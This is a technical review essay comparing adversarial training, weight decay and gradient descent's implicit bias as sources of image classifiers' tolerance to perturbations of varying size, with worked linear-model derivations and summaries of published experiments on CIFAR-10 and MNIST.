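# Adversarial training, weight decay and gradient descent as sources of tolerance to input perturbations of any size

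## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. Its developers usually judge it by its accuracy on pictures that come from the same collection as the training pictures but were kept out of training. In use, it also receives other pictures. Some pixels of the sensor may have died, the light may have changed, or somebody may have added a pattern computed to produce a wrong label. Researchers call an input altered by such a pattern an adversarial example. The pattern can be very faint. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

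Most work on tolerance to input perturbations begins by specifying which perturbations are allowed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed each pixel value in a set of small photographs to change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and trained their network against changes of that size. People who deploy a classifier seldom have such a specification, because nobody can list beforehand how the inputs will change or by how much. They can reasonably want accuracy to fall slowly as the changes grow, for many kinds of change. The question is which training method produces a classifier that behaves this way. The candidate methods either optimise robustness directly or might produce it as a by-product of something else.

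### Classifiers, loss and gradient descent

The input x is a vector of d numbers. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, d is 3,072. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, d is 784. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, or equivalently from 0 to 255. A neural network passes x through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to compute a score for each class, then picks the class with the highest score. The symbol θ stands for all the weights.

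Training needs a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model does worse on input x with correct label y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers the average loss in small steps. At step t it draws a small batch of training examples, computes the gradient of the batch's loss fₜ with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a short way against it:

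θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇fₜ(θₜ)

Here α is the learning rate. A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of the weights, and these settings may behave very differently on inputs outside the data. SGD ends at one of them, and its tendency to reach some settings rather than others that fit equally well is its implicit bias. An explicit regulariser is a term that the trainer adds to the loss to favour some settings over others.

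### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is a vector δ added to the input x before the model classifies it. Its size depends on the norm. For δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), two coordinates change, so the L0 size is 2. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4.

Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. Suppose one attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, and another changes a single value from 0 to 1. The single change is about 32 times larger in L∞, but it is smaller in L2 (1 against roughly 1.74) and nearly a hundred times smaller in L1. There is therefore no obvious reason to expect a model trained to withstand faint changes everywhere to withstand a drastic change in a few places. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial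 Frontiers*, note that current benchmarks do not cover such sparse perturbations.

For a given model and norm, the input margin of x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the model classifies differently.

### Attacks

An attack is a procedure for finding a harmful δ. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients through the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, or compute perturbations on another model and hope they also work on the target.

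The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, is a white-box attack of one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

No coordinate moves by more than ε, so ε bounds the L∞ norm of the change. A deep network's loss is not linear over that distance, so a single long step may miss nearby points where the loss is higher. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, projects the result back into the ε-ball, the set of points within distance ε of the original x.

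A network's measured accuracy depends a good deal on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples with ε = 8/255 and then attacked it at the same ε. Accuracy was 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. It was 64.2% against a black-box attack, in which they computed the seven-step examples on an independently trained copy of the network. The true worst-case accuracy could be lower than any of these figures.

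PGD searches for the highest loss within a given bound. Minimum-norm attacks instead search for the smallest δ that changes the label, so they estimate the input margin directly.

### Two training methods written out

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the trainer looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

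where E is the average over pairs of inputs and correct labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice each training step runs PGD on the current batch, replaces the inputs by their perturbed versions, and then takes an ordinary SGD step on those. This multiplies the cost of training by roughly the number of attack steps. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a milder version, with equal weight on the loss for clean inputs and the loss for FGSM inputs. Either way the trainer has to choose a norm and an ε before training begins, and what the method optimises is performance at that choice.

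Weight decay leaves the inputs alone and shrinks the weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the update as

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)θₜ − α∇fₜ(θₜ)

so that every weight loses a fraction λ of its size at each step, on top of the ordinary gradient step. With λ = 0.0005, a weight that has no effect on the loss halves in about 1,400 steps. Only weights that keep earning their size through the gradient stay large.

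Under plain SGD, adding the penalty (λ′/2)‖θ‖₂² to the loss, with λ′ = λ/α, produces the same steps as weight decay. The gradient of the penalty is λ′θ, and the step multiplies it by α to give αλ′θ = λθ, the amount that decay removes. (L1 weight decay penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead.) Loshchilov and Hutter prove that the equivalence does not hold for Adam, an optimiser that scales down each weight's step according to the size of its past gradients. Adam also scales down the gradient of the penalty, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they would under true decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lists SGD with momentum as another exception.

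This distinction matters because software libraries have often called the penalty "weight decay". In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, the most direct comparison of the two methods, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) trained their small CIFAR-10 network with Adam.

### Fault tolerance

The idea of failing gradually comes from engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Fault tolerance means avoiding failures when faults are present. A system that has lost some of its functions but still offers others is in a degraded mode.

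Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) apply the idea to classifiers in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*. They want performance to degrade gradually as faults become more severe, and to do so consistently across types of fault. Their tests included random noise, rotations, smooth deformations of the image and gradient attacks in two norms. The predicted label for a single image is either right or wrong, so only accuracy over many images can decline gradually.

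Faults can arise in a network's input or inside the network. The question here concerns input faults, which alter the input x and leave the network intact. An internal fault alters the computation but not x, as when a neuron stops responding or a stored weight changes. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) deals with bits that flip in the hardware while a network is running, and *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) deals with random internal faults, including weights that become stuck at zero or one. The older literature on fault tolerance in neural networks mostly concerns internal faults, but the word "robust" has been used for tolerance of both kinds. Tolerance of one does not imply tolerance of the other. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor accept that modern architectures may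 have some built-in tolerance to internal faults, but find their tolerance to input faults unconvincing.

Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can cause an error only if the system already contains a vulnerability. On this account, a perturbed image causes an error because training left a vulnerability in the model, which is a reason to look for the remedy in training.

### Unbounded perturbations and robustness curves

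"Unbounded" has a narrower meaning in this literature than the word suggests. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor raise the perturbation size from zero through the full range of valid inputs, or until accuracy drops below chance, rather than choosing an ε for their tests. They do this for attacks that suit different norms. The range is finite, since with pixel values between 0 and 1, no valid perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image exceeds 1 in L∞ or about 55 in L2. No one expects accuracy to hold up over the whole range, because a large enough change can turn any picture into uniform grey.

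*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "unbounded" to describe attacks that may change the input by any amount. Such an attack should always succeed, so the informative measure is how much distortion it required.

Both usages lead to the same graph, which shows, for each ε, the fraction of test images that the model classifies correctly with an input margin greater than ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed this graph, the robustness curve, to separate the analysis of robustness from the choice of a threshold and a norm. The curve starts at the accuracy on clean images and never rises as ε grows. Estimates made with attacks can overstate the model's robustness but not understate it, because an attack may miss the nearest misclassified point. A curve that declines slowly may therefore result from a weak attack.

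Suppose model A classifies 95% of clean images correctly, 80% under L∞ perturbations of size 4/255, and 5% at 16/255. Model B classifies 80%, 65% and 45% correctly under the same conditions. Model A is more accurate at 4/255 and model B is more accurate at 16/255, so their accuracy curves cross somewhere in between. A benchmark that uses a single perturbation size ε cannot show this crossing.

Trained networks behave the same way. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several published CIFAR-10 models with perturbations of three sizes. The accuracies below follow from their reported error rates. "Robust loss" is another defence trained for a fixed bound.

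| L∞ perturbation | Standard training | Adversarial training | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% |

Adversarial training is ahead at the smallest size and well behind at the other two. All three sizes lie within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 ordinarily use, so a researcher could plausibly pick any of them. Risse and colleagues also prove that the ranking can reverse any number of times as the size changes. For any two separate sets of perturbation sizes, one can construct data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier does better at every size in the first set and the other does better at every size in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 conference papers on robustness that they surveyed reported results at only one size.

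The rankings of recent defences still depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from the value a leading benchmark uses, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under L2, and all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two under L∞.

### Three positions

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor expect a penalty on the weights to improve a model's behaviour under many kinds of perturbation. The penalty does not involve ε, and *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) states that it is less specific to one attack than training on PGD examples.

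Mądry and colleagues hold that one should first state the set of perturbations a model must withstand and then train it against the strongest attack available within that set. If the loss stays small for every perturbation in the set, no attack using only those perturbations can succeed.

The remaining position is that gradient descent may produce tolerance to perturbations without weight decay or adversarial training. Among the weights that fit the training data, its implicit bias would lead it to ones that leave wide margins around the inputs.

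## What the two methods do to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier one can solve the attacker's problem exactly. Adversarial training and weight decay then become two short formulas, and much of the dispute between their advocates turns on how those formulas differ. Logistic regression is the usual case. The model has a weight vector w and a bias b, the label y is +1 or −1, and the prediction is the sign of w·x + b. The score of an example is s = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. The cross-entropy loss depends only on this score:

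ℓ(s) = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The loss is close to zero for large positive scores and 0.69 at a score of zero, and it grows almost linearly as the score becomes more negative.

### The worst perturbation

A perturbation δ changes the score by y(w·δ). If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by shifting each one by ε in the direction that lowers the score, which gives δ = −εy·sign(w). Coordinate i then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, for a total drop of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w. FGSM computes this same δ, so its single step is the strongest L∞ attack on a linear model.

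If the bound is on Euclidean length instead, the best attack moves the input straight towards the boundary, with δ = −εy·w/‖w‖₂, and the score falls by ε‖w‖₂. Under an L1 bound, the best attack changes only the coordinate whose weight is largest in absolute value, and the score falls by ε times that absolute value.

In each case the number that multiplies ε is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·δ over perturbations δ of size 1. The L1 and L∞ norms are dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself. The input margin of a correctly classified example is therefore its score divided by the dual norm of w.

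A linear classifier with w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5 gives the example x = (0.75, 0.5), whose label is +1, a score of 1.5. The weights have L1 norm 3, L2 norm about 2.24 and largest entry 2. Dividing the score by these values gives input margins of 0.5 in L∞, about 0.67 in L2 and 0.75 in L1. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.25 moves x to (0.5, 0.25) and lowers the score by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, from 1.5 to 0.75.

Halving w and b while leaving x unchanged again reduces the score to 0.75, but it also halves the norms of w, so the boundary and all three margins stay the same. Small weights alone therefore don't make the classifier more robust. Weight decay can widen the margins only if it leads training to a different boundary, which in practice mostly means a different direction of w.

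### Translation and scaling

Written side by side, the two objectives are:

- L∞ adversarial training: the mean of ℓ(s − ε‖w‖₁)
- L1 weight decay: the mean of ℓ(s), plus λ‖w‖₁

Adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss, while weight decay adds the same penalty outside it. For L2 attacks and L2 decay, the penalty uses ‖w‖₂ instead of ‖w‖₁. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that replacing the worst-case perturbation with a norm penalty inside the loss is exact for any norm and any convex loss that does not increase with the score.

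Galloway and colleagues describe the difference geometrically. The score equals ‖w‖₂ times the signed Euclidean distance from x to the boundary. An L2 attack subtracts ε from that distance for every example, so adversarial training shifts the data towards the wrong side of the boundary before computing the loss. Weight decay scales the loss by reducing ‖w‖₂ and leaves the distances unchanged.

In the example above, the attack and the halving both lowered a score of 1.5 to 0.75. For a second example with a score of 3, the attack would lower the score to 2.25, while the halving would lower it to 1.5.

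Scaling the weights affects the direction of w because it changes how much each example influences training. An example with score s pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, 1/(1 + eˢ). With scores of 1 and 5, these probabilities are about 0.27 and 0.007, so the example nearer the boundary pulls forty times as hard. If all the weights shrink tenfold, the scores become 0.1 and 0.5 and the probabilities about 0.48 and 0.38. The few examples near the boundary therefore determine the direction of w when the weights are large, but nearly all the examples contribute when the weights are small, which moves w towards the difference between the class means.

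Translation selects a direction differently. It subtracts ε times the size of every weight from the margin, so using a coordinate that separates the classes only weakly may lower the margin overall. A two-point dataset in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) illustrates this. The points are (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1, and the model has no bias. The direction with the largest ordinary L2 margin is (2, 1). With L∞ perturbations of size 1/4, the best direction is (1, 0), because the attacker can push the first point's second coordinate to zero, and the classifier then gains nothing from using that coordinate.

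### Does the adversarial penalty fade?

Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial training had an advantage over L1 weight decay because its penalty is inside the loss. Once the model classifies its examples confidently, the loss is nearly flat, so the penalty has little effect. L1 decay adds its penalty outside the loss, where it keeps shrinking the weights however good the margins are. They called L1 decay more "worst case" than adversarial training for this reason.

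The gradients confirm this. L1 decay pulls each nonzero weight towards zero with constant strength λ. In adversarial training, the strength is ε times the average probability that the model gives to the wrong label on attacked examples. With ε = 0.25, the pull is 0.125 when that average probability is one half and 0.0025 when it has fallen to 1%.

This also helps interpret an experiment that Goodfellow and colleagues offered in support. They trained maxout networks, whose hidden units each output the largest of several weighted sums, on MNIST. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well. L1 decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients allowed it to train but brought no benefit. The coefficient of 0.0025 is a hundred times smaller than ε, but the two numbers are not on the same scale. In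 the logistic model, as just computed, they push the weights toward zero equally strongly when the attacked examples have a wrong-label probability of 1%.

The 2014 paper gave a further reason why L1 decay is too harsh with many classes or layers. L1 decay treats each output of the model as if the attacker could perturb it separately, but usually no single δ is the worst case for every class's weights at once. Galloway and colleagues found the experiment thin because it was one result from one trial, with no architecture given and no statement of whether the decay was combined with adversarial training. The 2014 paper also did not report any trial of weight decay on logistic regression, the model its argument was about. These complaints seem fair to me about the maxout test, but they do not affect the algebra.

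The penalty fades if the data allow a linear boundary that classifies every training example correctly with an L∞ margin above ε. Scaling up that boundary's weights sends every attacked score towards infinity, and both the loss and the penalty's pull go to zero. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent approaches this limit with any constant step size. The direction of w converges to the one with the largest L2 margin on the perturbed data, but very slowly. On the two-point dataset, the error in direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and this expression is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

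If no boundary gives every example a margin above ε, then for any choice of weights at least one attacked example has a score of zero or less. The model gives that example's wrong label a probability of at least one half, so the pull cannot vanish. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that the pull was not guaranteed to fade and that adversarial training would worsen underfitting in a model that already underfits.

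Galloway and colleagues reported such a case when they trained logistic regression to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7 using FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. At first the model fitted poorly and most attacked examples lay on the straight part of the loss, where a penalty inside the loss acts like L1 decay. The weights shrank and the training loss rose. By the time the examples reached the curved part, few nonzero weights remained, and training changed those abruptly. The run reached the same sparse solution from either good or random initial weights, with or without added L2 decay.

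Galloway and colleagues also noticed that the 2014 paper's adversarial formula for logistic regression puts the penalty in the wrong place relative to the label. The printed loss is ln(1 + exp(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b))), so the penalty raises the loss for one class and lowers it for the other. They call the result asymmetric, but the problem is worse, because replacing b by b + ε‖w‖₁ removes the penalty altogether. Minimising the printed formula over w and b would therefore give ordinary logistic regression with the bias shifted by ε‖w‖₁. The paper's verbal argument is unaffected because it concerns the correct formula.

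### Very strong penalties

Making ε or λ very large is a good way to test the claim by Galloway and colleagues that weight decay "remains stable for all regimes" while adversarial training is limited to small perturbations. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with means μ₊ and μ₋, and let Δ = μ₊ − μ₋. The bias cancels, so the average score is w·Δ/2.

Because ℓ is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. For L∞ adversarial training this gives

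mean of ℓ(s − ε‖w‖₁) ≥ ℓ(w·Δ/2 − ε‖w‖₁)

A model with w = 0 and b = 0 has loss ℓ(0) = ln 2. A model can have a lower loss only if w·Δ/2 exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Since w·Δ/2 is at most ‖w‖₁ times half the largest absolute coordinate of Δ, no model does better than w = 0 once ε reaches half the L∞ distance between the class means. At that ε, the attacker can move both class means to the same point. For smaller ε, some nonzero w does better, because a small step from w = 0 along the coordinate with the largest mean difference reduces the loss.

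L1 decay has a threshold too. At w = 0 every example pulls with strength one half, so the loss gradient with respect to w is −Δ/4. The penalty holds w at zero as soon as λ is at least the largest absolute coordinate of Δ/4. The same reasoning works for the L2 norm. Squared L2 decay behaves differently, because the gradient of (λ/2)‖w‖₂² is λw, which vanishes at w = 0 and cannot balance −Δ/4 there. For large λ the solution is approximately

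w ≈ Δ/(4λ)

The weight vector becomes tiny but still points along the difference between the class means. If the penalty excludes the bias b, the boundary passes midway between the means, and the model becomes a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean.

| Training | Condition for w = 0 |
|---|---|
| L∞ adversarial training | ε at least half the L∞ distance between means |
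| L2 adversarial training | ε at least half the L2 distance |
| L1 decay, λ‖w‖₁ | λ at least a quarter of the L∞ distance |
| Unsquared L2 decay, λ‖w‖₂ | λ at least a quarter of the L2 distance |
| Squared L2 decay, (λ/2)‖w‖₂² | never, if the means differ |

The claim of stability holds for the squared L2 penalty, which is what people ordinarily mean by weight decay, but not for weight decay in general. Galloway and colleagues support the claim with equations that contain the unsquared norm, and with that norm a large enough λ drives the classifier's weights to zero, just as a large enough ε does. Whether the penalty is squared matters more here than whether it is inside or outside the loss.

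The thresholds also show what the solutions look like shortly before they collapse. Let the class means differ by Δ = (0.8, 0.4), so that L∞ adversarial training collapses at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.35, a model with positive weights can beat w = 0 only if its second weight is less than a third of its first. As ε approaches 0.4 the second weight has to disappear. L1 decay also drops the second coordinate as λ approaches its own threshold of 0.2, while squared L2 decay tends towards the direction (2, 1). For a boundary midway between the means, the input margin of a class mean is then:

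| Direction of w | L∞ margin | L2 margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (2, 1) | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The sparse direction is better against small changes to every coordinate but worse against a large change to a single coordinate. The difference can be much bigger with hundreds of coordinates.

A large ε can at worst make the exact solution ignore the input. Galloway and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a large ε can teach the model to prefer wrong predictions because they keep it on the steep part of the loss, where it can go on shrinking the penalty. This does not follow from the objective. With the norm of w held fixed, raising any example's score always lowers the loss. By the inequality above, any w with a loss below ln 2 also has an average score greater than ε‖w‖₁, which is positive. And because the attacked loss is convex in w and b, training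 cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum.

Feng and Paudice show, however, that for any ε and any number of steps there is a dataset on which gradient descent with a large constant step remains a fixed amount above the lowest loss, and on which the loss goes up infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss eventually falls at every step. It may therefore be fair to call adversarial training "unstable" even where the classifier it approaches is harmless. The result is for full-batch gradient descent, so it does not automatically apply to training on small batches.

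### Threes and sevens

We can compare these predictions with measurements on the 3-versus-7 task, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced to show that even a linear model has adversarial examples. Their logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of clean test images and 99% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

Galloway and colleagues returned to the task four years later. They set the initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the direction that very strong squared L2 decay approaches. This cut the FGSM error to about 60% before any training. They then trained for 10,000 steps with L2 decay. They also tried several other methods, mostly starting from random weights. The clean error in the last row below follows from their reported accuracy of around 96%. They give no clean error for the strongest L1 decay.

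| Training | Clean error | FGSM error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference of class means, no training | 5.2% | about 60% |
| Difference of class means, then L2 decay | 4% | 59% |
| L2 decay from random weights, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 decay from random weights, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 decay, λ = 32 | – | 25% |
| FGSM training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

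Either the values of λ are on a different scale from the formulas above, or training stopped well short of the minimum. With pixels between 0 and 1, the class means differ by at most 1 in any coordinate, so with an averaged loss any L1 coefficient over 0.25 would give w = 0.

Weight decay makes the baseline much more tolerant of this attack but lowers clean accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points. L2 decay does not do as well as FGSM training at the same clean error. All three L2-type results lie between 59% and 64%, close to the result for the untrained class-mean classifier, as we would expect if L2 decay had already brought the weights near their limiting direction and could improve the result little further. L1 decay helps more because an L∞ attack exploits the L1 norm of the weights.

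Galloway and colleagues nevertheless preferred L2 decay because the sparse solutions were vulnerable to a different attack. They chose a few pixels where the FGSM-trained and L1-decayed models had their largest positive and negative weights, and set those pixels to 1. The FGSM-trained model did no better than chance with about 20 of the 784 pixels changed. The model trained with neither defence withstood this attack but not FGSM. The model with class-mean initialisation and L2 decay held up reasonably well against both, and its accuracy declined slowly as each perturbation grew. Galloway and colleagues add that dead pixels in a camera could have a similar effect without an attacker.

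This is good evidence that robustness to faint changes everywhere can come at the expense of robustness to drastic changes in a few places, and the margins in the two-coordinate example show why. It is weaker evidence on how the models rank under sparse attacks. The attack was described as black-box, but its pixels were chosen from the weights of the sparse models, so it was not necessarily the worst few-pixel attack on the others. The comparison also varies both the training method and the norm, since FGSM training corresponds to an L1 penalty and the model that did well under both attacks had an L2 penalty. L1 decay also produced weights vulnerable to the same few-pixel attack, so the choice of norm may matter more here than the choice between training on attacked inputs and penalizing weights.

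The paper also reports training on perturbations along the gradient itself rather than its sign, which gave similar weights. But the attack, as described, multiplies the normalised gradient by 100 and then caps the change to each pixel at ε. This is still an L∞ bound, so the experiment does not provide the missing comparison with L2 adversarial training.

Training failed when they raised ε to 0.5, which they attributed to the class centroids overlapping. This is consistent with the threshold derived above, since half the L∞ distance between the means cannot exceed 0.5 on this pixel scale, so w = 0 minimises the exact L∞ objective at that setting. They suggest reducing ε during training and setting it separately for each image, according to its distance from the class mean. They see the extra settings as another argument for weight decay, which has only λ to tune.

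The two groups also disagree about whether it is reasonable to expect a classifier to tolerate perturbations of ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so people can read the digits through changes of this size. Galloway and colleagues reply that an attack on their class-mean model produces a recognisable 3 over a 7, or a 7 over a 3, and that some of these images are ambiguous to people as well. They connect this with the view that a decision boundary is vulnerable when it tilts away from the nearest-centroid boundary.

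### Norm penalties as robust training

Some theorems show that training with a norm penalty is equivalent to training against a particular kind of attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved the first such result for the support vector machine, a linear classifier with the loss max(0, 1 − s). They give the attacker one budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no linear boundary separates the data, the worst total loss under this budget equals the ordinary total loss plus c times the dual norm of w. The equality holds because every boundary misclassifies some example, and the loss is linear at that example, so the attacker can use the whole budget there and raise the loss by c times the dual norm.

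Adversarial training gives every example its own perturbation budget. With m examples and a budget of c for each, the attacker has mc in total, which Xu and colleagues consider too conservative when the disturbances are neutral noise rather than attacks. They think this is why a norm-penalised classifier, whose budget is shared across all the examples, often does better under such noise than one trained against a separate worst case for each example.

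Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, obtained the corresponding result for logistic regression. Their attacker may replace the training data by any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of it, which means that the attacker moves the data by at most ε on average. If labels cannot change, the worst expected loss equals

mean of ℓ(s) + ε × (dual norm of w)

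When distance is measured in L∞, this is L1 weight decay with λ = ε. The equivalence holds here even if the data are separable, because the attacker can move a very small fraction of an example's probability very far. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016) and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) contain equivalences that cover both logistic regression and support vector machines.

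Adversarial training limits how far each input can move, while a norm penalty limits only the average movement, so a single input may move any distance. This gives some formal support to the idea that weight decay is less tied to one perturbation size. However, the penalty still depends on a choice of norm, as the 3-versus-7 results show. The theorem also lets inputs move anywhere in space, whereas real pixel values have a limited range, so for images the penalty overstates what the attacker can do.

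The theorem for logistic regression also explains the special behaviour of squared L2 decay, which never collapses the classifier because the robustness it requires levels off. A solution w of the squared problem with coefficient λ also solves the unsquared problem with coefficient λ‖w‖₂, so it protects against an average L2 movement of λ‖w‖₂. As λ grows, w shrinks roughly as Δ/(4λ), and λ‖w‖₂ rises towards a quarter of the distance between the class means without reaching it.

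Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training for linear regression with lasso and ridge regression, which penalise the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm of the weights. With squared-error loss, the loss on an attacked example is the square of the sum of the absolute error and ε times the dual norm of the weights. On data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten input variables, L∞ adversarial training gave weights almost indistinguishable from lasso weights as the penalty varied. L2 adversarial training tracked ridge regression closely until ε became large, when its weights became exactly zero. The threshold they prove for this, applied to balanced labels of ±1, is again half the distance between the class means.

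The two methods differ at small ε. When the model has more weights than there are examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Ridge regression approaches the one with the smallest L2 norm only as its penalty goes to zero, while adversarial training reaches the corresponding minimum-norm solution exactly for every ε up to a positive threshold. Suppose there is a single example x with length 1 and target 1, and the weights are αx. The attacked error before squaring is |1 − α| + ε|α|, which is smallest at α = 1 for any ε below 1 and at α = 0 for any ε above 1, so adversarial training jumps from a perfect fit to zero weights as ε passes 1. Ridge regression gives α = 1/(1 + λ), which declines smoothly as the penalty λ grows, so weight decay responds more gradually than adversarial training in this example.

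Adversarial training has the compensating advantage that a suitable ε does not depend on the noise level in the targets, as Ribeiro and colleagues show for the L∞ case. To guarantee a small prediction error, lasso needs a penalty proportional to that noise level, which the trainer seldom knows.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studied how L2 adversarial training by SGD arrives at such solutions in linear regression on Gaussian inputs with many coordinates. Up to constant factors, the error under attack evolves as it would in ordinary regression with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive squared L2 penalty. When training converges, the final weights are a ridge regression solution. In this model, choosing ε therefore in effect chooses a weight decay coefficient, although calculating one from the other is roundabout.

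The correspondence changes form outside linear models. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the linear results to kernel methods, which fit a linear model to nonlinear features of the input. For general binary classifiers, *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result that rewrites adversarial training as ordinary training plus a penalty on a measure of the decision boundary's length. That penalty depends on where the boundary lies in input space. In a linear model, the norm of w determines how quickly the score changes with the input. A deep network has many layers of weights between the input and the score, so a penalty on those weights affects the boundary only indirectly.

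## The case for weight decay in deep networks

Galloway and colleagues attribute most adversarial examples found in practice to overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training images along with the features that distinguish the classes. Its predictions then depend on those details, which an attacker can alter without visibly changing the picture. On this view, a regulariser that limits overfitting should help against any perturbation that works through such details, including kinds not used in training. Adversarial training helps against the perturbations it includes but, they argue, tends to worsen other weaknesses. They also think earlier researchers dismissed weight decay too quickly by ruling out any defence that seriously lowered accuracy on clean images.

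### Boundary tilting

Overfitting can bring a decision boundary close to the data with almost no loss of accuracy. Tanay and Griffin (2016) explained how in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. The images in a dataset vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are almost always blank. If a boundary tilts along a direction in which the images hardly vary, nearly all of them stay on the same side of it, but it now passes much closer to them. A small step in that direction is then enough to cross it.

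Suppose the data have two coordinates, both normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.001. The classifier's boundary is a line through the origin, perpendicular to a weight vector w, and θ is the angle between w and the first axis. Tanay and Griffin calculated that turning w from θ = 9° to θ = 81° changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data. The point (1, 0) is a distance cos θ from the line, so its L2 margin falls from 0.99 to 0.16.

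For real classes, the natural reference is the nearest-centroid classifier, whose weights point along Δ, the difference between the class means. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, showed that when the two classes are equally common, the average distance of the training images from the boundary is

(‖Δ‖₂ / 2) · cos θ

Here θ is the tilting angle between w and Δ, and distances count as negative for images on the wrong side of the boundary. The average distance is largest when there is no tilt and approaches zero as the tilt approaches a right angle. It is an imperfect measure of robustness because the bias cancels out, so a boundary that puts every image on the same side can have the same average as one that passes midway between the means.

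In the 2016 paper they tested whether overfitting causes tilting. They made artificial images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other, then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. The lowest expected error rate for any classifier on such data was 2.5%. A support vector machine with regularisation misclassified 2.2% of the training images, and its weights were tilted about 3° from Δ. Without regularisation it fitted every training image, including the pure noise, and its weights were tilted about 87° from Δ. Barely visible, noisy-looking perturbations, much like those that fool deep networks, then changed its predictions.

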